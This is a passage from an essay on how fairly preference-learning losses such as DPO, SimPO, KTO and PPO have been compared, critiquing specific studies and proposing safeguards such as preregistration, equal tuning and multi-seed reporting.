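The seed bug makes these standard deviations hard to interpret. Li writes that for 12 of the 20 losses, the runs with all five seeds ended training at exactly the same loss value, as one would expect if every run saw the data in the same order. The models also answered without any randomness, so identical models should have identical scores. Yet the scores vary across seeds for all 20 losses, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 5.13 points. The scores and the loss values may come from different sets of runs, but Li doesn't explain the mismatch.

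DPO's standard deviation matters most because all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs. Li later repeated DPO with three genuinely different seeds and got scores of 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. Their sample standard deviation is 0.75. (Li gets 0.61 by dividing by the number of runs rather than by one less.) If the true value were 2.27, three runs would agree this closely about one time in ten, so the two figures are compatible. But if the true value is nearer 0.75, ORPO's four-point lead would easily pass the corrected test.

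Some of the 3B reruns also look suspicious. With seed 42, DPO scored 16.45% both in the original run and after the correction, although at 1.5B the correction changed the score for that seed from 51.18% to 49.58%. SimPO scored 6.90%, or 91 correct answers, in the original run, in the rerun and with LoRA. Some of these entries may be copies of one run.

### SimPO with DPO's β

Li says that the variants used the default settings from their original papers, but lists β = 0.1 for SimPO, a common value for DPO. Meng and colleagues searched β values between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. Even the wider search in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) included no value below 0.3 for SimPO, while its DPO values ranged from 0.01 to 0.3.

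The effect follows from SimPO's loss. In training, each pair has weight σ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is the average log probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Li used γ = 0.5. Suppose the preferred response's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one's, so that Δ = 1. With β = 2, the weight is 0.18, and training concentrates on other pairs. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.60, almost the same as the 0.62 at Δ = 0, and it falls to 0.5 only when the preferred response's tokens are about 150 times as probable. The loss therefore keeps training hard on pairs that the model already gets right, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the damage.

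A small β also shrinks the whole training signal, but Li used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels out changes in the signal's overall size. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) similarly argues that β determines how much less weight SimPO gives to pairs with a large gap, and that SimPO's results are therefore highly sensitive to β.

The wrong β probably explains part of SimPO's poor result at 1.5B, but measuring how much would require a run with a suitable value. It can't explain all of it, because SimPO gained ten points at 7B with the same β. Meng and colleagues had warned that earlier researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak, which seems to have happened to SimPO in Li's study.

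Cost is the main reason for relying on default settings. Li's study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost around $700. Mahadik and colleagues needed about 8,450 GPU-hours of training to explore the settings of DPO alone, though on more and newer models. Tuning 20 losses that thoroughly would exceed most academic budgets.

### A broad search with a noisy judge

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did far more tuning in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They compared about 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. A workshop version of the study, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, had covered one fewer. They started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and used TL;DR summaries and the Anthropic dialogues as tasks. For each algorithm, they tried three values each for the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one algorithm-specific setting, and they consulted the original authors about the choices.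 The table shows some of the win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online version | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several responses it generated.

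Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the order of the algorithms near 69% is mostly luck. The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a method with a true win rate of p will have a measured win rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Differences between methods then shrink to 40% of their true size, and a method that always beats the SFT model scores only 70%. GRPO's 75% is above that limit. Chance could explain the excess, but the judge's mistakes may also favour GRPO. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the two-billion-parameter reward model used in training, so both may favour some of the same responses.

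The search for learning rates may also not have gone low enough. Spangher and colleagues list 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as the values they tried. Their table of best settings covers 16 algorithms in three set-ups, and 33 of its 48 learning rates are 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tried. Another nine are 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't among the listed values, and none is 10⁻⁵. Lower learning rates might therefore have improved many of the algorithms, and there is no reason to expect them all to improve equally. The researchers interpret the pattern as evidence that cautious updates work best. They also acknowledge that their search covered little of the possible range and that any single algorithm might have done better if they had focused on it.

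They chose the best runs by training reward and word overlap with reference texts. This can pick a model that has learned to exploit the reward model. One of their examples of bad output repeats a word fragment over and over. Such a choice might explain why IPO matches DPO on TL;DR but trails it by 18 points on the Anthropic data, where IPO's selected run used ten times DPO's learning rate.

### Where the retests agree

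When researchers give each loss reasonable settings, most DPO variants score close to DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found this for pairwise losses, and Ahrabian and colleagues found it for LN-DPO and SimPO. Even without tuning, 17 of the 19 variants in Li's experiment scored within about four points of DPO.

Saeidi and colleagues also found small gaps on most tests, although one of their tables appears to show a larger one. It lists averages on seven reasoning tests after SFT of 68.8% for KTO and 65.6% for DPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.3%. The 65.6% is DPO's average on two question-answering tests and seems to have been copied by mistake from another table. With the correct figure, KTO leads by 0.5 points, not 3.2.

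These results make it unlikely that a typical new loss outperforms DPO by ten points or more across different models and tasks. They don't show that the losses are equivalent, since most of the experiments were too small to detect differences of a point or two.

### KTO and school mathematics

Three studies compare KTO with DPO on GSM8K, and they give different answers. The last column shows KTO's score minus DPO's, in percentage points.

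| Study | Starting model | Training data | KTO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | General chat preferences | +4.1 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Raw Mistral 7B | General chat preferences | +6.1 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Chat version of Mistral 7B | General chat preferences | +4.7 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2 11B after SFT | Mathematics | −4.3 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | +2.1 |
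| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | −3.6 |

The fourth row comes from *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024), which split correct solutions into steps and created the rejected responses by replacing the digits in a step with random ones. On these pairs, DPO reached 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. The SFT model had scored 55.4%.

The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Saeidi and colleagues trained on chat data, so their GSM8K scores measure a side effect of that training on mathematics. KTO also did much better than DPO in a similar set-up in the SimPO paper. In *PORT*, the two responses in a pair differ only in their digits. DPO compares them directly, while KTO treats each as a separate good or bad example, which may make it harder for the model to learn that only the digits matter.

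Tuning is the other likely cause. Saeidi and colleagues used one learning rate and β = 0.1 for all methods, and both may have suited KTO better than DPO. Lahlou and colleagues write that they tuned each method extensively, but they tuned DPO far more than the others. For DPO, they searched the learning rate, number of epochs, β and optimiser. For IPO and KTO, they kept DPO's learning rate and number of epochs and varied only β. They also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which inflates the scores and probably helps DPO most because it had the longest search.

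For ORPO, they tried three learning rates and six values of the weight on one part of the loss. The best result came from the lowest value of each, with a learning rate 1/800 of DPO's. ORPO's score was within 0.01 points of the SFT model's, so the chosen run probably changed the model very little. If so, the 3.5-point gap between DPO and ORPO compares DPO with almost no preference training.

*PORT* cites Saeidi and colleagues as also finding that DPO outperforms its variants. But in the version of their study that appeared at a 2025 student workshop, they conclude that KTO consistently does best.

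### PPO's rank

PPO beat DPO in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, but Spangher and colleagues found that it scored about ten points lower than DPO. In their study, PPO scored lower on both tasks with both judge models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Their version of DPO was online, unlike the one most papers use, so it learned from the model's latest responses, as PPO does. They also tried β = 0 for DPO and selected it in two of three set-ups. In the original DPO, β = 0 would make the loss constant, and the model would learn nothing. β must therefore mean something else here, perhaps the weight of an additional penalty.

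PPO, however, was probably tuned too little. The PPO-specific setting in the search was the temperature, and the search did not include the larger batches or normalised advantages that had greatly raised PPO's score in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. In both TL;DR set-ups, the best temperature was 2, which was the highest value tried and an unusual choice for generating text.

Spangher and colleagues suggest instead that PPO constrains the policy too much, because it limits the size of each update in addition to applying the KL penalty. Their results fit both explanations. A test with a well-tuned PPO and the same online DPO could distinguish between them, but none of these studies includes one.

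### The earlier debate about image generators

Li compares the null result for DPO variants with a well-known study of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers proposed many new losses for GANs, and each paper reported an improvement.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven of these losses on four image collections, using nearly the same network for all of them. They tried 100 random settings per loss and collection, then retrained the best version 50 times with new seeds. The study would have taken one graphics processor almost seven years. The table shows average scores for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

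| Loss | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS GAN, one of the two original losses | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no loss that was best in every case and no evidence that any loss consistently beat NS GAN. A weak loss with a large search budget could beat a good one with a small budget. They concluded that many reported improvements may have come from more tuning and computation, and that comparing only the best scores is meaningless.

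The results in the table are less negative than this summary suggests. WGAN has a better average than NS GAN on all four collections, although its lead on digits is negligible. On faces, WGAN GP scores 30.0 and NS GAN 55.0, where lower is better. The results show that the losses differ in quality and that the best one depends on the images.

The comparison with Li's experiment is also weaker than it looks, because Lucic and colleagues tuned every loss and found that the settings recommended in the original papers were often not good enough. Li reached the same conclusion using default settings, without the tuning that made Lucic and colleagues' result convincing.

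A null result about losses is also weak evidence about other changes. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and more complex images might reveal bigger differences. *StudioGAN* (2022) later compared several network designs in one software library. It reports that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and is harder to train on collections with very different kinds of images.

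### Why neutral comparisons can still be unfair

A group with no method of its own has no reason to favour one, but it may also have no reason to make sure that each one works properly. In a large neutral comparison, a very low score may be reported without anyone looking for a bug. In Li's study, the 0.5B model solved 19.6% of the GSM8K problems before training and 0.15% after training with CISPO, an online method. The KL divergence was no longer a valid number. Li labels the result pathological but still reports it as a property of the method. The estimate that online training adds about nine points depends on SGRPO alone, since the other two online methods did worse than DPO.

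Shared software removes differences between implementations, but it also lets one mistake affect many methods, as Li's seed bug affected every offline method. A mistake in a single loss is just as hard to notice if the group has never seen that loss work well. Independent groups with separate code are more likely to find such errors.

Equal search budgets still favour methods with few settings to tune. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair, because users also find it harder to tune methods with many settings. They are more concerned about popular methods, for which other researchers have already found good settings. DPO has a similar advantage over a loss published a month ago, and a neutral group's comparison will still favour DPO if it uses default settings for both.

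Groups that propose no method can still have a stake in the result. A paper that overturns a common belief attracts more attention than one that finds modest differences, and Li was also introducing a software package for this kind of comparison. Spangher helped to develop DRO, one of the algorithms in the study, so the study was not strictly neutral. There is no sign that this helped DRO, which finished in the middle with win rates of 58% to 61% under the larger judge.

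## Practices that make a comparison harder to bias

Even neutral comparisons can go wrong, so procedures that leave less room for bias are useful. Most of them involve making choices before anyone knows the results and treating every method alike.

### Before the first training run

A team can begin by writing down its claim, its main metric and its list of tasks. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), which collects advice from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study algorithm selection and configuration, warns that the hypothesis "our method is better" is too vague. A more useful claim would be that, with models of seven to nine billion parameters, a new loss beats DPO by at least two points on AlpacaEval 2 and drops at most one point on GSM8K.

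The choice of metric can make a modest result look impressive. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times is right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts are. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Fixing the metric in advance takes very little effort and prevents a team from switching to the more flattering one later, but the team can still choose a metric that it already expects to favour its method.

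The rule for choosing tasks should be stated. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe how honest researchers drop datasets after seeing the results. When a method does badly on a dataset with some unusual property, they decide that the property makes the dataset unsuitable, even though nobody had listed it as a reason for exclusion. Boulesteix et al. recommend setting the criteria beforehand and reporting every later exclusion.

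A preference-learning paper could choose its tests by a rule, such as using every test from an earlier paper, including those in the appendix. It should also include a test on which the new method will probably lose, such as GSM8K for a loss that pushes the model strongly towards a chat style. Extra tests take fairly little compute because they need no further training. The rule may still favour one method, but readers can at least see it and object.

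A claim about tasks in general needs many more tasks than most papers use. If the lead of one method over another varies between tasks with standard deviation s, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of d is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

In the sample-size calculation, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Boulesteix and colleagues give an example in which detecting a 3-point difference in error rate, with a standard deviation of 7 points, requires 43 datasets. Most of the comparisons they reviewed used between two and eleven, and SimPO's main table has three.

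### Tuning every method in the same way

Every method should get the same hyperparameter search procedure and a comparable budget. Eimer and colleagues add that the search range should include the usual default values and be wide enough to contain the best one. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, researchers should extend the range and search again. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a new loss, follows part of this advice by reporting a search for all methods, with five learning rates, and stating the ranges.

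To save computing time when developing AlphaPO, Gupta and colleagues ran DPO with the best settings the SimPO team had published, and tuned AlphaPO by starting from SimPO's best settings and adjusting one at a time. AlphaPO therefore benefited from a new search as well as SimPO's, while DPO was not tuned further.

Equal tuning doesn't have to take more training runs. A team that tries 24 settings of its own method and one of the baseline does 25 runs, while trying 12 settings of each would take 24. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, say researchers must tune their own method and the baselines a "similar amount", but admit that a similar amount is difficult to define.

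Researchers should choose settings using prompts outside the test set. This requires a few hundred extra prompts and the cost of judging the responses. It prevents a setting from being chosen because it happened to do well on the test prompts, but the chosen setting may still have benefited from a lucky training run. Even careful teams skip this step. Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT model by its performance on the test set. DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO all started from that model, so the choice probably favoured none of them, but it may have raised all their scores slightly.

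### Final runs and ideas from clinical trials

Once the settings are final, the team should train each method again with several seeds and check that the seeds change the training. Comparing the final loss of two runs would have exposed the fault in Li's software. Eimer and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as the budget allows, instead of fixing them to make the results look stable. Using five seeds instead of one adds eight runs for a pair of methods. These runs don't test whether the result holds for another model or dataset.

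Boulesteix and colleagues compare benchmark studies with clinical trials, with datasets as the patients and methods as the treatments. Clinical researchers normally analyse every patient they enrolled, including those who stopped taking the drug, because leaving them out could make the drug look better. Researchers running a benchmark study would likewise keep every task in the analysis and decide beforehand how to score a method that crashes, for example by giving it the score of the worst method.

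This rule would be unfair to a baseline that crashed because of a bug, so someone has to decide which failures to investigate. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest making that decision blind. A colleague labels the methods A, B and C, and the team decides which results look suspicious without knowing which method produced them. This takes little effort and would counter the habit of looking for bugs only in one's own method. In preference learning, though, the inventors might recognise their method from its response lengths or training logs.

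A benchmark comparison can also include a placebo model, trained on the same text as the real one but with labels that carry no information about which responses people prefer. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes such a control, trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of them. Its weights moved as far in total as those of a normal DPO model. The paper used the control to study weight changes, not benchmark scores. If such a control gains as much on a benchmark as the real model, learning preferences can't explain the gain.

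The analogy between comparing methods on datasets and testing treatments on patients has limits, as Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors can usually recruit a reasonably representative group of patients, but nobody can draw a random sample from all possible datasets. Also, if an expert in each method runs only that method, the comparison can't separate the quality of the method from the skill of the expert.

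### Reporting differences and publishing every run

The results should include the paired difference between methods on each task, with an interval, and a correction for the number of comparisons. Eimer and colleagues advise choosing the statistical test when designing the experiment. Otherwise, a team that finds no significant difference can keep testing parts of the data until one shows a significant difference. They also prefer reporting exact p-values to labelling results "significant" or "not significant". These practices take no extra computing, but they can't repair a biased comparison. If the baseline had poor settings, even a narrow interval will be centred on the wrong difference.

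Publishing every run lets readers see how much a result depends on the settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for PPO, GRPO and DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of language models, includes searches over the learning rate, β and batch size for ordinary, length-normalised and online DPO. It warns that scores can be compared only within a single table, because the tests changed during development and the judges differ from those used for its main results.

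Publishing the models' responses as well lets anyone apply a different judge or check for padding without training a model. Li released the raw outputs along with the code and settings. Readers still can't see runs that a team never recorded or chose to leave out.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, a team reports that its new method wins 44.0% of comparisons on 800 chat prompts and DPO wins 40.0%. The team tried 24 settings of its own method and picked the one that scored best on those 800 prompts. It ran DPO once, with default settings. It used one judge and one seed. A second team then repeats the comparison.

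When the best of the new method's 24 versions is first chosen using 400 other prompts, a different version wins. It scores 43.0% on the original 800 prompts, so the new method's lead falls to 3.0 points.

Next the team tunes DPO, trying six values of β with each of four learning rates. The version that does best on the 400 prompts scores 41.2% on the 800. That version uses the lowest learning rate in the range, so the team adds two lower rates for each β. The best version now scores 41.6%, and the new method's lead is 43.0 − 41.6 = 1.4 points. The new method's best settings were not at the edge of their ranges.

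A second judge from another model family scores the same responses and gives the new method 39.0% and DPO 38.6%. The team had decided in advance to average the two judges' scores, so the new method's lead is (1.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.9 points. Finally, the team trains both methods with four more seeds.

| Stage | New method | DPO | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 44.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
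| New method's settings chosen on other prompts | 43.0% | 40.0% | 3.0 |
| DPO tuned in the same way | 43.0% | 41.6% | 1.4 |
| Average of two judges | 41.0% | 40.1% | 0.9 |
| Average of five seeds | 41.2% | 40.2% | 1.0 |

The first team had also tested mathematics and general knowledge but left out the results because the method was meant for chat. The second team restores both tests and runs them with all five seeds. A negative number means DPO did better.

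| | Chat | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with each seed | 0.9, 2.6, −0.7, 1.9, 0.3 | −4.1, −5.6, −3.2, −4.9, −3.7 | 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Average lead | 1.0 | −4.3 | 0.1 |
| Standard error from seeds | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Standard error from test items | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Combined standard error | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Interval, corrected for three tests | −2.2 to 4.2 | −6.9 to −1.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

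For chat, the five leads have a standard deviation of 1.30 points, which gives a standard error of 1.30/√5 = 0.58. To find the error from the prompts, the team averages the lead on each prompt over all seeds and judges. These 800 averages have a standard deviation of 34 points, which gives a standard error of 34/√800 = 1.20. The combined standard error is √(0.58² + 1.20²) = 1.33. A Bonferroni correction for three tests widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors in each direction, so it extends 3.2 points each way. The result is approximate, partly because both errors include some noise from randomness in the models' outputs.

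The new method is clearly worse at mathematics, and it is unclear from the audit whether it is better at chat. The best estimate of its chat lead is one point, but the interval includes zero and, barely, the published four points. More seeds would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts. Using four times as many prompts would halve the error from prompts to 0.60.

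### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website with a time stamp, and later report where they departed from the plan (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). In a stricter form, the registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue for registered reports in language processing and suggest preregistration questions for different kinds of study.

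Hofman and colleagues use two preregistration forms for machine learning, because researchers can't know the best settings before tuning. Before training, researchers record the question, data, metrics and baselines. After tuning but before the test, they record the final model, its settings and any changes to the plan, and state whether they have already used the test data.

Six PhD students tried preregistration on a task that gave them 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Without the registration forms, several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the one with the better training results. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but stuck to the registered one. Yet when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that reused the test data.

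This study is evidence that preregistration can change researchers' behaviour, at least with an organiser present to remind them of the rules, but it was too small to show whether preregistration makes published results more accurate. Preregistration also doesn't make a plan fair, since a team could register a plan to try 100 settings for its own method and only one for DPO.

### Checklists and signed records

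Conferences have mostly relied on checklists that ask authors whether their paper reports details such as the number of search trials. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) compared the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced, though part of the increase may not be real because the later figures are self-reported. Reporting rates then barely changed between the four conferences.

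Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect some of these authors answered "yes" throughout without checking. They also cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, where 39% of authors said they had provided code but reviewers confirmed it for only 28%. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers at that conference found the checklist answers useful for judging a submission.

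Checklists mainly improve disclosure. An author who tuned the new method 100 times and DPO once can satisfy a checklist item on the number of trials by reporting both numbers. A reader may then notice the imbalance, but it doesn't violate the checklist.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want conferences to require proof that a reported number came from a real run. They print two plausible results tables and ask which is real, although they made up both. In their system, a program observes each run and an independent service signs the record. The service also logs failed and interrupted runs, so a paper would have to show how many runs took place and how many the authors kept. Authors would find it harder to hide unsuccessful tries, although they could still do runs outside the system. The record would not show whether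 the baseline had sensible settings.

Checking shared code has had limited success. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, of which 40% came with code or other materials. Only 44% of those materials ran successfully. Committees set up to check them brought no statistically significant improvement.

### Shared code, retests and their cost

Shared code makes it easier to compare many methods. In Li's software, researchers can add a method by writing only its loss function, and the software trains and tests every method with the same code. Independent retests with separate code can still catch faults in the shared code, and Buchka and colleagues' bioinformatics study remains the best evidence that such retests matter.

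The cost of such retests varies widely. The table applies Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour to all four studies, although they used different hardware.

| Study | What it covered | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Many methods, mostly small models, default settings | 235 | $700 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | DPO alone, five model sizes, many settings | 8,450 | $25,000 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight losses, several models, tuned | 15,600 | $47,000 |
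| Ahrabian and colleagues | Three losses, one model, wide search | 86,000 | $258,000 |

Li's study needed little compute because it used short runs and didn't tune the methods. The studies that used more compute produced more trustworthy results, but about fewer methods or models.

### Objections

The most common objection to these practices is that small research groups can't afford them. Gupta and colleagues needed eight GPUs for about 2.3 hours per run, or 18.4 GPU-hours, with models of seven and eight billion parameters. At that rate, the 25 runs behind the published result in the worked audit would cost about $1,400. The 68 runs in the audited comparison would cost about $3,750, not counting the judges' fees. A group that can't pay the difference could try 12 settings per method and use three seeds, for a total of 28 runs. It would be less sure of the result, but it would still treat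 both methods equally, for little more than the original cost.

Fixing a plan in advance need not slow down exploratory work, in which researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Eimer and colleagues accept exploration without a hypothesis, but ask researchers to decide at the start whether a project is exploratory or tests a specific claim. They also recommend starting with small prototypes. A team can try a hundred ideas on a small model without registering any of them, then settle on a method and test it properly. All 68 runs in the audit would take six and a half days on one machine with eight processors, which is a short delay for a project that has already lasted months. Leech and colleagues point out that evaluation is easier to plan in advance than the messy work of designing a model.

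The objection to fixed task lists is more serious. If every paper uses the same prompts, researchers will keep the ideas that happen to work on them, and the field will slowly overfit to the test even if each team tunes on separate prompts. Leech and colleagues call this meta-contamination. Their suggested remedies include keeping tests secret and regularly replacing old ones. A plan can also specify how the prompts will be chosen without listing them, for example by promising to use 1,000 requests that users send in the month after training ends. Scores on new prompts are harder to compare with those in older papers, so the team has to rerun the baselines on the new prompts.

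### Questions for a published table

Readers usually can't repeat the experiments, but they can learn a lot from the paper and its appendix. If these leave out details of the comparison, the new method may still be better, but the table is weaker evidence that it is.

- Is the lead larger than chance would explain? For a win rate near 50%, dividing 100 by the square root of the number of prompts gives a rough threshold in percentage points. It is 3.5 points for 805 prompts, 4.5 for 500 and 11 for 80.
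- How many settings did the authors try for each method? The appendix often lists the ranges, and multiplying the number of values for each setting gives the size of the search. Does any winning value lie at the edge of its range?
- Did the authors choose the settings on the benchmark itself or on separate prompts?
- Did the baseline improve on the starting model, and does its score match what other papers report for the same model, data and judge?
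- Did all methods train on the same pairs with the same labels? Copied scores and downloaded models need particular care.
- Did the judge, or a close relative of it, also label the training data? And how long are each method's responses?
- Which tests are missing? The paper from which the authors took their set-up may have included mathematics or safety tests that they dropped.
- How many seeds did the authors use, and do the results differ between them?
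- Does the abstract claim more than the tests cover?
- Have other researchers compared the same two methods? Later papers that use both as baselines are a good place to look.
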